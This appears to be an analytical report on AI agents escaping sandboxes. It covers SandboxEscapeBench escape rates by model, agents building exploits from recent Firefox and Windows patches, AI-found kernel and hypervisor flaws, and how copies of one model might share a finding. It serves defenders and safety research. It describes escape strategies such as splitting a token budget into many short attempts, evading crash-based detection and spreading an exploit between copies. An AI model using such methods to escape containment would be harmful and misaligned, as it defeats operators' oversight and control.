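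Critics answered that a mixed network takes more work to run and may not be safer. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) objected that staff with two systems must follow two sets of vulnerabilities, and recommended better patching and configuration management instead. By 2010 Bruce Schneier was also criticising the argument for diversity, though he had co-written the 2003 report that made it. In Schneier on Security's *Software Monoculture*, he wrote that one operating system secured by experts is far safer than two configured by less expert administrators. He added that two systems provide very little diversity compared with the millions of genomes in a natural population, and that a network is roughly as secure as its weakest part.

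Schneier's last point depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose an operator splits 1,000 sandboxes equally between two products, and each product has an independent 1% chance each month of a shared exploit that breaches every sandbox using it. An average of ten sandboxes are breached each month, the same as with a single product. The chance of losing all 1,000 in one month falls from 1% to 0.01%, but the chance of losing at least 500 rises from 1% to almost 2%. Splitting therefore helps if the operator mainly fears losing the whole fleet, but hurts if the attacker needs only one escape, say because every host holds the same password to the operator's internal network.

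Businesses mostly stayed with one product. Three years after the report, they were still betting that diversification would cost more than it was worth, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*. Their choice is weak evidence about the risk, because much of the damage from a large outbreak falls on other people.

A compromise is to run the same software everywhere but automatically vary its internal details on each machine. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Microsoft announced such a change for Windows Vista, which would scramble the arrangement of code so that an attack would not work identically on every machine. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) analysed how attackers would react and concluded that a monoculture with this kind of automated diversity is a very sensible defence.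 Operators still have only one product to patch, and a copied exploit may need extra work on each host.

Against agents, the benefit of scrambling code differently on each machine depends on how much extra work it takes to adapt an exploit. A worm carries a fixed set of instructions and may crash on a machine that differs, whereas an agent that receives a nearly working exploit can try to repair it. Automated diversity would probably still slow the spread, but by less than it slowed worms. It does little against a flaw in a program's logic, which behaves the same however the code is arranged.

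### What uniformity gives the defender

Similarity between agents can also delay the first discovery, because their searches overlap and every copy of a model misses the flaws that the model can't find. A fleet running several different models would cover more of the possible flaws, so mixing models could make the first escape happen sooner while making a simultaneous escape less likely.

Identical hosts are also easier to patch. The operator builds and tests one image and can install it everywhere, and a fault in the update shows up on the first few machines. With two sandbox products, the same staff must do this twice. Rausand and Lundteigen mention that some industries avoid diversity because it adds complexity and people make more mistakes in maintenance.

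Slower patching can cancel the benefit of splitting a fleet between two sandbox products, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a product has ten serious flaws a year, never two at once, and the operator patches each in seven days. Every host is then exposed for 70 days a year. If the operator splits the fleet between two such products and each patch takes ten days, every host is exposed for 100 days a year. Assuming the two products' flaws appear at unrelated times, at least half the fleet is exposed on about 173 days a year, though the whole fleet is exposed on only about 27. The extra three days per patch are a guess, and an operator with good automation might lose no time.

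Once the operator has recognised one escape, it can also send every identical host a rule that blocks the same behaviour. In the example of a thousand copies that cannot communicate, escapes after the first come at about one an hour. A rule that reaches every host a day after the first escape, long before the seven-day patch, would therefore hold the total to about 25. If the copies can pass the exploit on within minutes, all thousand will have escaped before the rule arrives.

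## Experiments on AI agents escaping containers

The earlier examples used invented success rates. Marchand and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and AISI, measured real ones with SandboxEscapeBench, a public set of 18 tasks in which an agent must escape a container. AISI announced the first results in March 2026, and the researchers added newer models when they revised the paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

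### How the tasks work

In each task, an agent runs in a Docker container or a Kubernetes pod (one or more containers that Kubernetes runs as a unit) with a deliberate weakness. The container runs inside a virtual machine, which serves as the host, so an agent that escapes is still inside a second sandbox.

The agent can run shell commands and submit an answer. It is told to escape, but not which weakness to look for. It can reach the internet but has no search tool. To confirm that every task can be solved, the researchers gave models a working script and had them run it.

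Four tasks involve orchestration, eight involve the runtime and six involve the kernel. For patching, a more useful division is between the eight tasks with configuration mistakes, such as excessive privileges, and the ten with software flaws that a patch would fix. Those ten flaws are listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, with entries dated from 2016 to 2024. The six easiest tasks all involve configuration mistakes.

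A security expert rated each task from 1 to 5, mainly by how long it would take a professional who knows container escapes. Level 1 tasks should take less than ten minutes and level 5 tasks one to two hours. Two more experts rated the tasks independently. Each pair of experts agreed on only 9 to 11 of the 18 ratings, but most disagreements were by a single level.

During development, models found four unintended ways to escape. Two used default login credentials on the virtual machine, and two used a kernel flaw other than the one the task was meant to test. The researchers closed all four. They were looking for escapes and still missed some, so an ordinary operator probably misses some too.

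### Scores by model and difficulty

Each model was due to attempt each task five times, for a total of 90 runs. The nine original models could use up to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words that a model reads or writes) per run, and four later models could use up to 100 million. The table gives success rates for three models from Anthropic, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last row covers only the ten patchable flaws.

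| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (2.5 million tokens) | Claude Opus 4.6 (100 million) | Claude Mythos Preview (100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (3 tasks) | 1.00 (0.80–1.00) | 1.00 (0.80–1.00) | 1.00 (0.80–1.00) |
| Level 2 (3 tasks) | 1.00 (0.77–1.00) | 1.00 (0.80–1.00) | 1.00 (0.80–1.00) |
| Level 3 (7 tasks) | 0.41 (0.26–0.58) | 0.69 (0.52–0.81) | 0.86 (0.71–0.94) |
| Level 4 (2 tasks) | 0.00 (0.00–0.32) | 0.00 (0.00–0.28) | 0.30 (0.11–0.60) |
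| Level 5 (3 tasks) | 0.14 (0.04–0.40) | 0.33 (0.15–0.58) | 0.87 (0.62–0.96) |
| All 18 tasks | 0.52 (0.42–0.63) | 0.66 (0.55–0.75) | 0.84 (0.76–0.91) |
| Ten patchable flaws | 0.13 (0.06–0.26) | 0.38 (0.26–0.52) | 0.74 (0.60–0.84) |

The older models were less dangerous to a carefully configured host than their overall scores suggest. Opus 4.5 escaped in about half its runs, but mostly by exploiting configuration mistakes. It exploited only two of the ten patchable flaws, and OpenAI's GPT-5 exploited one. The other seven original models, including both open-weight models, exploited none.

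The later models did much better. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each succeeded in 44% of their runs against patchable flaws, and Mythos Preview succeeded at least once on every task in the set. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, less than five months later.

Some of the improvement may come from the larger token budget rather than the models themselves, but it is hard to say how much. Opus 4.5 ran out of tokens in essentially every failed run, so it might have solved more tasks with 100 million tokens.

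The confidence intervals for single tasks are wide. Five successes in five runs give an interval from 0.57 to 1.00, and zero successes give one from 0 to 0.43. The intervals reflect only the variation between repeated runs on these 18 tasks, so another 18 flaws could give quite different scores.

Marchand and colleagues give Opus 4.5's overall score as 0.52 in the full results, 0.49 in the main text and 56% in the section on later models. The scores probably differ because they were calculated differently. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 44 runs, which is 0.49 of the 90 planned and 0.52 of the 84 that the full results appear to include. It also solved 10 of the 18 tasks at least once, which is 56%. This is the fair figure to compare with Mythos Preview's 100%, which is also the share of tasks solved at least once.

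The main text also lists no successes at levels 4 and 5 for the original models, but the full results list two for Opus 4.5 on one level 5 task. During development, Opus 4.5 escaped from that task through an easier kernel flaw. The two successes may have used that flaw, though the researchers say they blocked the route. Either route required an unpatched kernel.

Level 4 was harder for the models than level 5. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of its ten runs at level 4, and the other twelve models never succeeded. The level has only two tasks, which is too few to support much of a conclusion, and the experts did not find them especially hard. One of the additional experts rated both tasks at level 3, and the other rated one of them at level 3. Both tasks use Kubernetes, which the later models often broke, and all seven of Mythos Preview's failures at level 4 followed a crash. The low score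 may reflect a fragile test environment as much as a difficult exploit.

Newer models didn't always score higher. GPT-5.2 scored 0.27 overall, compared with 0.49 for GPT-5. GPT-5.2 stopped before its tokens ran out in 92% of its failed runs, and about 46% of all its runs contained some refusal to continue. Its score partly reflects how often it stopped early or refused, so an attacker who got it to continue might do considerably better.

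### What a run costs in tokens, money and time

Success rates rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget, so going from 100,000 tokens to a million added about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. This is an average over many tasks, and success on a single flaw can jump suddenly once the budget is large enough. Telling two of the models which flaw was present sped up both at budgets below 100,000 tokens, so finding the flaw seems to be the main obstacle early on.

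With 100 million tokens, the later models followed this trend on easy tasks until they succeeded every time. On harder tasks their success rates levelled off, but Marchand and colleagues consider this inconclusive because crashes caused much of it. Some evidence from other kinds of attack suggests that the gains continue. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) cites a separate AISI study of attacks on simulated corporate networks, which found the same logarithmic growth with no plateau. The best run in that study completed 22 of 32 attack steps with 100 million tokens.

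Opus 4.5 exploited one old kernel flaw in four out of five runs. Many of the original runs cost about a dollar each, and at that price each escape through the flaw would cost about $1.25. The later runs could use up to 40 times as many tokens, and a run that used them all would cost far more.

The benchmark limits tokens, not hours, but the run times give a rough idea of speed. GPT-5.4 Pro's runs averaged about eight and a half hours, unusually long for the later models, mainly because of errors connecting to OpenAI's service. Even that is only about a twentieth of the seven-day patching time in the earlier examples. The comparison overstates the attacker's advantage, though, because these flaws are old and working exploits for them are already public.

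### When many short attempts beat one long one

An attacker with a fixed number of tokens can use them on one long attempt or divide them among several copies of the agent. An appendix to the paper examines this choice by looking at how many tokens the successful runs used.

On one task, in which the container had an excessive privilege, successful runs all used similar numbers of tokens, which suggests that each run needs a minimum amount of work. If that minimum were 200,000 tokens, an attacker with a million tokens could make five attempts long enough to succeed, while twenty attempts of 50,000 tokens would all fail.

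On another task, in which the host's processes were visible from inside the container, successful runs varied widely in length. Some agents succeeded quickly and others wandered first, which suggests that luck mattered more. Several copies making short attempts may then do better than one making a long attempt, because one of them may take a good route early.

Most successful runs across the original models had fewer than 25 messages, but more than a tenth of the successes by Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had over 100. This suggests that an attacker could start with many short attempts and, if those fail, give a few copies much larger budgets.

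The appendix's conclusion is an inference from the lengths of successful runs, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of different ways to divide one fixed budget would be. Also, its two main examples are configuration mistakes, and exploiting a kernel flaw may need a longer minimum run.

### Crashes as a warning

Mythos Preview crashed its own sandbox in all 14 of its failed runs. Sandbox crashes accounted for 65% of failures for Opus 4.6, 63% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 47% for GPT-5.5. The median crash began 16% of the way through the run for Mythos Preview, 39% for Opus 4.6, and 4% to 5% for the two GPT models.

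An operator who investigated every crash would have noticed all of Mythos Preview's failed attempts. Marchand and colleagues count crashes as failures partly for this reason and partly because a crash stops the agent from doing anything more.

Crash monitoring is much less useful against attempts that succeed. Of the ten patchable flaws, Mythos Preview exploited five in every run and another three in three runs out of five each. Even against one of those three, a single copy was more likely to escape than to crash. An operator who waits for a crash before acting could easily see nothing until the agent is on the host.

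A crash is also weak evidence of whether the next attempt will fail. Mythos Preview crashed on some runs of a task and solved it on others, so an operator who automatically replaces the broken sandbox and restarts the same agent may be giving it another try. Keeping the agent stopped until someone finds the cause of the crash would be safer.

### Limits of the design

The researchers put a known weakness in every task, so the scores measure how often an agent exploits a flaw that is present, not how many real hosts have one. Estimating the risk to a fleet also requires knowing what share of its hosts are unpatched. If 20% of hosts lacked a certain patch and a model exploited that flaw in 60% of runs, the model would have a 12% chance of escaping through it in a single run on a randomly chosen host.

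The flaws are also old enough that they may appear in the models' training data, and each has a published exploit that the agent might reproduce or download. AISI says every successful breakout in the first results used a previously disclosed vulnerability. Developing an exploit from a recent patch, or finding an unreported flaw, could take far longer.

The scores don't cover escapes through a hypervisor, so they don't apply to agents in microVMs. They also don't measure how often agents would try to escape without being told to, or how many attempts a watchful operator would catch.

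The benchmark could also understate what agents can do. The researchers used a simple set-up, and say that agents with web search, lasting memory or better planning tools might perform better. One model has now solved every public task at least once, so those tasks can measure little further progress. AISI keeps a private set for its own tests.

### Later models and other tests

Research similar to SandboxEscapeBench often does not measure how frequently agents escape containers. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, groups SandboxEscapeBench with five other papers on escapes and adversarial tests. One of the five, RedCode, for example, tests whether agents will run or write risky code, and SandboxEval checks for leaks in the software used to test models.

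Edera, which sells a hypervisor-based sandbox, applied the 18 tasks to its own product. In its *Container Escape Benchmark*, Edera says it ran 14 of them on a live cluster and judged the other four from the product's design. It counts 16 attacks as blocked and one as mitigated. The remaining attack succeeded because the operator had given the sandbox access to the host's files, a mistake that a hypervisor cannot correct. Edera was assessing its own product, and it checked whether the escape methods work there but did not remeasure how often agents find them.

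Edera also gave Claude Opus 4.6 several days, root access and the product's documentation, and the model did not escape. This is modest evidence that the hypervisor withstood an agent looking for new flaws. It was one test with one model, and a newer model might do better.

Edera quotes Marchand and colleagues as concluding that correctly configured, up-to-date container runtimes still provide appropriate isolation for current models. In the revised paper, which includes the Mythos Preview results, they instead advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

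A newer model has since done better against a virtual machine. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test in which GPT 5.6-Cyber twice escaped from an ordinary virtual machine, working for about 12 hours at a stretch, but failed to escape from Firecracker. The post also counts a third attempt as an escape, although the agent crashed the host after about an hour and did not get out.

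## Experiments on exploiting published patches and finding unknown flaws

Every patchable flaw in SandboxEscapeBench already had a published exploit, so the benchmark gives little idea of how long an agent would need to develop one. Anthropic measured this more directly in 2026 by giving its models recent patches and having them develop exploits from them. It also had the models search widely used software for unreported flaws.

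### Exploits built from recent patches

Xiao and colleagues started with SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. For each of 18 security fixes, they gave agents the source code change and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The agents had no internet access and did not see the original bug report. Each of six models had three attempts at each flaw, with up to three million tokens per attempt.

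The first task was to write a proof of concept that crashed the unpatched engine but not the patched one. Models that succeeded had three more attempts to turn it into an exploit. An exploit counted only if it read a secret file outside the engine's sandbox. Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 exploited two flaws, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 exploited one each, and the other two models exploited none.

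For the second, harder target, Xiao and colleagues chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel from January and February 2026, all of which let an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it. The agents had no source code, so they worked from the compiled programs, an automatic reconstruction of the code and Microsoft's short advisories. Mythos Preview exploited eight of these flaws too, and no other model exploited any. The flaws postdate the models' training data, so the models cannot have memorised the answers.

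| Mythos Preview's results | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws tested | 18 | 21 |
| First proof of concept | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| All proofs of concept | 14 in about 3 hours | 18 within 6 hours |
| Flaws exploited | 8 | 8 |
| Time for a fix to reach users | Median of 19 days to a release | 7 days to reach 90% of a fleet, forced restart on day 11 |

U(T), the unpatched share when the exploit first works, is close to 100% for both Firefox and Windows. Mythos Preview's first Firefox exploit would have existed 18 days before Mozilla released the fixed version, and even the slowest of the eight would have been ready with more than 18 days of the median gap remaining. Xiao and colleagues say that all eight Windows exploits would have been finished before any device managed by Autopatch received the update.

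The Firefox times don't include the time an attacker watching a public repository would need to pick out the security fixes from all the other code changes. The agents already had the fixes identified for them, along with Mozilla's severity ratings.

### What the times and costs include

These times already depend on several copies working in parallel, because Xiao and colleagues took the fastest of three attempts at each flaw. They also timed each flaw from the start of work on it, so an attacker who wanted all eight Firefox exploits in 12 hours would have to work on all 18 flaws at once. That would take 54 copies, three for each flaw. The copies also share some work, because all three exploit attempts start from the model's fastest proof of concept.

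With one copy per flaw, the simple search model suggests that each exploit would take up to three times as long on average, or about a day and a half for the slowest. The Windows times also leave out about two hours spent reconstructing the code. Neither correction changes the comparison with a seven-day patch, although a single copy working on the flaws one at a time could easily need more than a week.

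The 18 proofs of concept for Windows cost about $2,200 at Anthropic's prices, and the eight exploits cost $15,700, or nearly $2,000 each. If the $15,700 covers three attempts at all 21 flaws, each attempt cost about $250, compared with about a dollar for many of the original runs in SandboxEscapeBench.

Ten Firefox flaws and 13 Windows flaws were not exploited, but three attempts at each are too few to show that they can't be. Fifty attempts at one Windows flaw would cost about $12,500 at the same rate. Xiao and colleagues made 50 attempts per Firefox flaw with three of the models, but only at the proof-of-concept stage.

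Operators often delay a patch when the vendor considers exploitation unlikely. Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 Windows flaws. Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept for 13 of those 14, and a full exploit for one that Microsoft rated "unlikely". Xiao and colleagues think the ratings reflect what human researchers can do and may need to be revised.

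### How close this is to a container escape

Neither target is a container runtime or a hypervisor. The Firefox tests used only the JavaScript engine, without the rest of the browser's defences. The Windows tests are more relevant, because the attacker starts as an ordinary program on the machine and attacks the kernel, as an agent in a container would. An agent attacking Linux would also have the source code. But containers usually block some of the system calls open to an ordinary user, so a kernel exploit that works for such a user may fail inside a container.

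Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence on Linux in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They gave Claude Mythos Preview a list of 100 known kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and, for more than half of them, wrote working exploits that gave an ordinary user root privileges. One of the more complicated exploits took under a day and cost under $2,000.

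These flaws were older than the Windows ones, so the model's training data might have included information about them. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, since the model wrote similarly sophisticated exploits for previously unreported flaws. The two Linux exploits they describe in detail also require network administration rights, which most hardened machines withhold.

In a larger test, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's models on ExploitGym, an academic benchmark of 898 patched flaws in open-source projects, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. The models had two hours per flaw and started with an input that triggered it. Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws (17%) and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. The researchers had switched off several standard defences, so the rate against a properly configured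 kernel would probably be lower.

In another 69 tasks, Mythos Preview got in by a route other than the intended flaw. Patching only the intended flaw might not have stopped those attacks. Operators who track their exposure one flaw at a time could miss this risk.

ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview took full control of the engine's process by exploiting 21 of them, while no other model did so with any of them on the same set-up. For one of the flaws, the public exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Reliability is especially valuable to an attacker who wants to reuse an exploit on many hosts.

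### Searches for unknown flaws

An agent searching for an unreported flaw has no patch to guide it. Carlini and colleagues had an agent rate each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. They assigned each copy of Mythos Preview a different file, starting with the highest-rated, and had another agent check the reports. Assigning different files kept the copies from finding the same flaw hundreds of times.

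Carlini and colleagues made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000. The most serious result was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network but not gain access to it. The runs also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but they point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

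The copies were looking at different files, so one success in a thousand runs does not show how often a copy given the right file would find this flaw. Such a copy might succeed half the time or almost never.

Mythos Preview searched hundreds of files in FreeBSD, a related operating system. After several hours, it had found a flaw that had gone unreported for 17 years and written an exploit for it, with no human help after the initial request. The exploit gives anyone on the internet full control of a server running a particular file-sharing service. The flaw was unusually easy to exploit because the defences that would normally block it happened not to cover that part of the code.

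Linux was harder to exploit. The model found many kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over the network, but after several thousand scans it could not exploit any of them remotely. It did succeed with local attacks, and in nearly a dozen cases it combined two, three or four flaws to give an ordinary user root privileges. The lack of a remote exploit does little to reassure an operator of AI agents, because an agent already runs code on the host.

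When Anthropic announced the model, it said maintainers had already patched the kernel flaws in its main example. Most of the other chains were still unpatched or had only just received fixes. Patching one flaw can break a whole chain, but an attacker with several spare flaws may be able to repair it.

The remote result may already be out of date. According to The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026), Anthropic said in October that it had exploited a flaw in the kernel's networking code to run commands as root on servers that use an optional extension. Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux did not yet have fixes.

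### The virtual machine monitor flaw

The finding closest to a hypervisor escape comes from Carlini and colleagues, who report that Mythos Preview found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor in production use. A hostile guest could use the flaw to write outside its own memory into that of a host process and easily crash the process, but the model could not turn the flaw into an escape.

Carlini and colleagues did not name the software because the flaw had no patch when they wrote. Judging by the dates and descriptions, it was probably Firecracker. On the same day, 7 April 2026, Amazon Web Services published a bulletin, *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), in which it described a very similar flaw in Firecracker, provided the fix and thanked Anthropic for the report.

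If it is the same flaw, few operators were at risk of an escape. It affects only hosts with an optional feature switched on. AWS says that running code on the host would require further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel, and that the flaw affected none of its own services. In the Trail of Bits test, GPT 5.6-Cyber also failed to escape from Firecracker.

These results suggest that escaping from a microVM was still considerably harder for such models than gaining root on Linux. However, the results come from only a few attempts on one or two products, and an attacker could make many more attempts.

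Anthropic's public dashboard, updated on 2 November, also lists a flaw the company found in the container runtime runc and two in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user gain higher privileges (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic rates the runc flaw as medium severity. That flaw involves a hostile container image, so an agent that cannot choose the image it runs in may be unable to exploit it.

### Kernel flaws that other teams found with AI

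XBOW, which develops automated security testing, found a Linux kernel flaw in code originally written for IBM mainframes. According to Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries*, few people had examined this code, and a recent reorganisation of the kernel had made it reachable on ordinary machines. Human reviewers thought the flaw too weak to matter. XBOW's system handled most of the process, from auditing the code to developing an exploit that gave root privileges.

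The attacker needs network administration rights, which Docker does not give a container by default but many privileged containers have. OSV's *CVE-2026-72018* (2026), the flaw's entry in a public database, rates the severity at 7.8 out of 10, or "high", while Red Hat's *Bug 2516386 (CVE-2026-72018)* (2026) rates it "medium".

Kernel developers fixed the flaw in July, but the database entry appeared only on 15 August. An operator who waited for the entry would have acted at least two weeks after attackers could read the fix.

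Qualys, another security company, used Mythos Preview itself. It asked the model to look for a particular kind of kernel flaw and, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Yet Another Linux Kernel Vulnerability Discovered*, had to narrow its instructions several times. This suggests that a skilled person may still need to guide the search. The model found a flaw in XFS, a widely used file system, and wrote a working demonstration that gave root privileges. Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, reports that Qualys verified the demonstration and that the flaw was nine years old. Qualys is not a fully independent source, because it had access to the model through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for companies and open-source developers that defend important software.

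*Researcher Says AI Helped Develop Linux Traffic-Control Race Into Root Exploit* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a third case, published by the security company STAR Labs. The researcher, Lee Jia Jie, said AI helped him find a kernel flaw and speed up work on the exploit. He did not disclose the model, the prompts or a record of the session, so the AI's contribution is difficult to separate from his own.

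Lee's exploit still gives a rough idea of how quickly an attacker can use an exploit once it exists. It worked in all ten of his test runs, taking between 9 and 111 seconds. Nobody had independently reproduced those figures, and the exploit needs rebuilding for each kernel package. But on a fleet of identical hosts, reusing an exploit like this one would take negligible time compared with developing it.

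Another researcher, Kyle Zeng, had independently found the same flaw and reported it shortly before a hacking competition. If AI tools lead many people to the same flaws, attackers may find it harder to keep a zero-day secret for long. That would partly offset the advantage of finding flaws faster, but one coincidence is weak evidence that it will happen.

### How far to trust Anthropic's figures

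Anthropic was testing its own model and had a commercial interest in impressive results. It also kept most of the evidence secret. When Carlini and colleagues wrote in April, over 99% of the flaws they had found were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) said the launch was accompanied by "a barrage of hair-raising anecdotes".

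As a partial remedy, Anthropic publishes a hash of each report, a short fingerprint that anyone can later check against the full text. A match will show that Anthropic had the report when it claimed to, but the hash cannot show in advance that the flaw is real or serious.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had assessed a sample of 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical in open-source software. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws and 62.4% to deserve a high or critical rating. The model therefore overstated the severity of many real flaws.

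Ottenheimer, a security writer and critic of the company, objects that the 90.6% covers only those of the 23,019 findings that humans checked. He is right that it should be applied to the rest with caution, especially since Anthropic sends the most serious findings for review first. By November reviewers had checked 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them, but the total had grown to 37,966, so outside firms had still not checked about five in six.

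A second objection concerns Firefox. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits for flaws in an earlier version of the browser's JavaScript engine, while Opus 4.6 wrote two in several hundred attempts. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on Ottenheimer's blog flyingpenguin, argues that the total depends heavily on two flaws that are especially easy to exploit. It puts Mythos Preview's success rate on the other flaws at around 4%, about the same as Sonnet 4.6's.

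The objection is valid against using 181 as a measure of how many different flaws the model can exploit. It is weaker against the later patch study, which counts each flaw once and removes duplicate exploits. In that study, Mythos Preview exploited eight of the 18 flaws and Sonnet 4.6 exploited one. Two very exploitable flaws would also be enough for an attacker who needs only one escape.

Academics developed ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Anthropic ran its own models on both, and the ExploitBench team verified the results and transcripts. AISI also tested Mythos Preview and found that it was better at attacks than earlier models but could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. By May, according to Anthropic, AISI had reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both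 of the institute's simulated network attacks from start to finish.

SandboxEscapeBench is still the best independent check for containers, but the main evidence on how fast the model can exploit a newly published patch comes from Anthropic itself. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of similar ability to be widely available within six to 12 months, which would make it easier for others to repeat the measurements.

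### Fixing what the searches find

Defenders can run the same searches and fix the flaws before attackers find them. According to Anthropic, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 that it found while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla controls the code and the releases, so it can act on a report quickly.

Most open-source projects depend on volunteers and have been much slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Several maintainers said they were short of time, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic's dashboard, updated on 2 November, covers flaws of all severities and shows how the numbers fall between discovery and fix.

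| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws from the models | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the reported flaws. The true share may be a little higher because some projects release fixes without announcing them. Many of the reports were also recent. Anthropic's May figure of two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw can include only flaws that already had a patch, so it leaves out the 86% that were still waiting for one.

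Ottenheimer asks why Anthropic does not attach a patch to each report if its models are so capable. Attaching patches would probably help, but maintainers would still have to review them and check that they break nothing. Companies fixing their own code have moved faster. Customers of Anthropic's security tool used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Anthropic has to confirm a flaw, report it and wait for a maintainer. An attacker running the same searches can skip most of these steps, going straight from a promising finding to an exploit and ignoring the other findings.

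Each fix also puts operators at risk until they install it, because attackers can start from it as the agents did in the patch study. The number of fixes is already rising. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a maker of security products, contained over five times as many patches as usual.

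## Evidence on whether copies of one model succeed and fail together

The number of sandboxes that agents can escape through a single flaw depends partly on how alike the copies of the model are. If every copy can exploit the flaw, they can all escape without help, but if only one in a thousand can, the rest need it to share what it found. Two of the studies already described ran the same model on the same flaw several times, so their results give a rough idea of which case is more realistic.

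### Repeated attempts by one model

When Xiao and colleagues gave three models 50 attempts at writing a proof of concept for each of the 18 Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven. Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one.

Fifty successes in 50 attempts suggest a true success rate of about 93% or more. Extra copies add almost nothing to the chance of success on such a flaw, though they can save a little time because some runs finish sooner. They also don't help if the rate is zero, and they help most at rates in between. At a rate of 10%, ten copies have a 65% chance of at least one success, and fifty have over a 99% chance.

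An attacker using Opus 4.8 would therefore gain more from extra copies than one using Mythos Preview. With three attempts per flaw, Opus 4.8 wrote a proof of concept for 11 flaws and Mythos Preview for 14. Opus 4.8 was fully consistent on only one flaw, so it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for at least ten of its 11, compared with at least seven of 14 for Mythos Preview. Running a weaker model many times can partly make up for its weakness at writing proofs of concept, but each model had only three attempts at turning a crash into an exploit, so their consistency at that stage is unknown.

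Marchand and colleagues made five runs per task in SandboxEscapeBench and counted a run as a success only if it ended in a complete escape. The table sorts the 18 tasks by how often each model succeeded.

| Model | Tasks solved in every run | Tasks solved in some runs | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 11 | 3 | 4 |
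| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 6 | 0 |

On nearly every task, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each escaped in either all five runs or none. Five runs are too few to tell an escape rate of 100% from one of 80%, but if most rates had been near 50%, far more tasks would be in the middle column.

The later models have more tasks that they solve in some runs but not all, probably because, as models improve, they succeed on hard flaws in some runs before they succeed in every run. Of the eight tasks that Opus 4.5 never solved, Mythos Preview, which had a larger token budget, solved three in every run and five in some runs.

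In the same results, a run by Opus 4.5 had a 12% chance of escaping, averaged over the ten patchable flaws. But if one copy has escaped through a flaw, a second copy facing the same flaw has about a 58% chance of escaping too. For Mythos Preview, the chance rises only from 74% to 81%.

The increase is large for Opus 4.5 because it could exploit only two of the ten flaws, so an escape means the host has one of those two. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect for separately written programs. The 58% is very rough, since it depends on ten runs against two flaws. Even so, an operator who sees one copy of a weaker model escape has good reason to expect more escapes from hosts with the same flaw, while with a model like Mythos Preview the operator should expect them before any copy escapes.

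All runs on a task had the same instructions. Copies in a real fleet do different jobs and have different material in their contexts, so they may behave less alike than these runs did.

### What one copy's finding is worth to the others

A copy that finds a flaw could direct the others to it. Marchand and colleagues tested something close to this by giving Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 a hint that named the flaw or the type of weakness. The hint helped both models when they had few tokens. With more than about 100,000 tokens, GPT-5 did about as well without the hint, but the hint still roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks and markedly reduced the number of tokens it needed to succeed.

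Marchand and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 gathers useful information about its environment when it explores without a hint, and that a hint makes it narrow its search too early. Another possibility is that GPT-5 usually recognised the flaw without the hint and got stuck trying to exploit it. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

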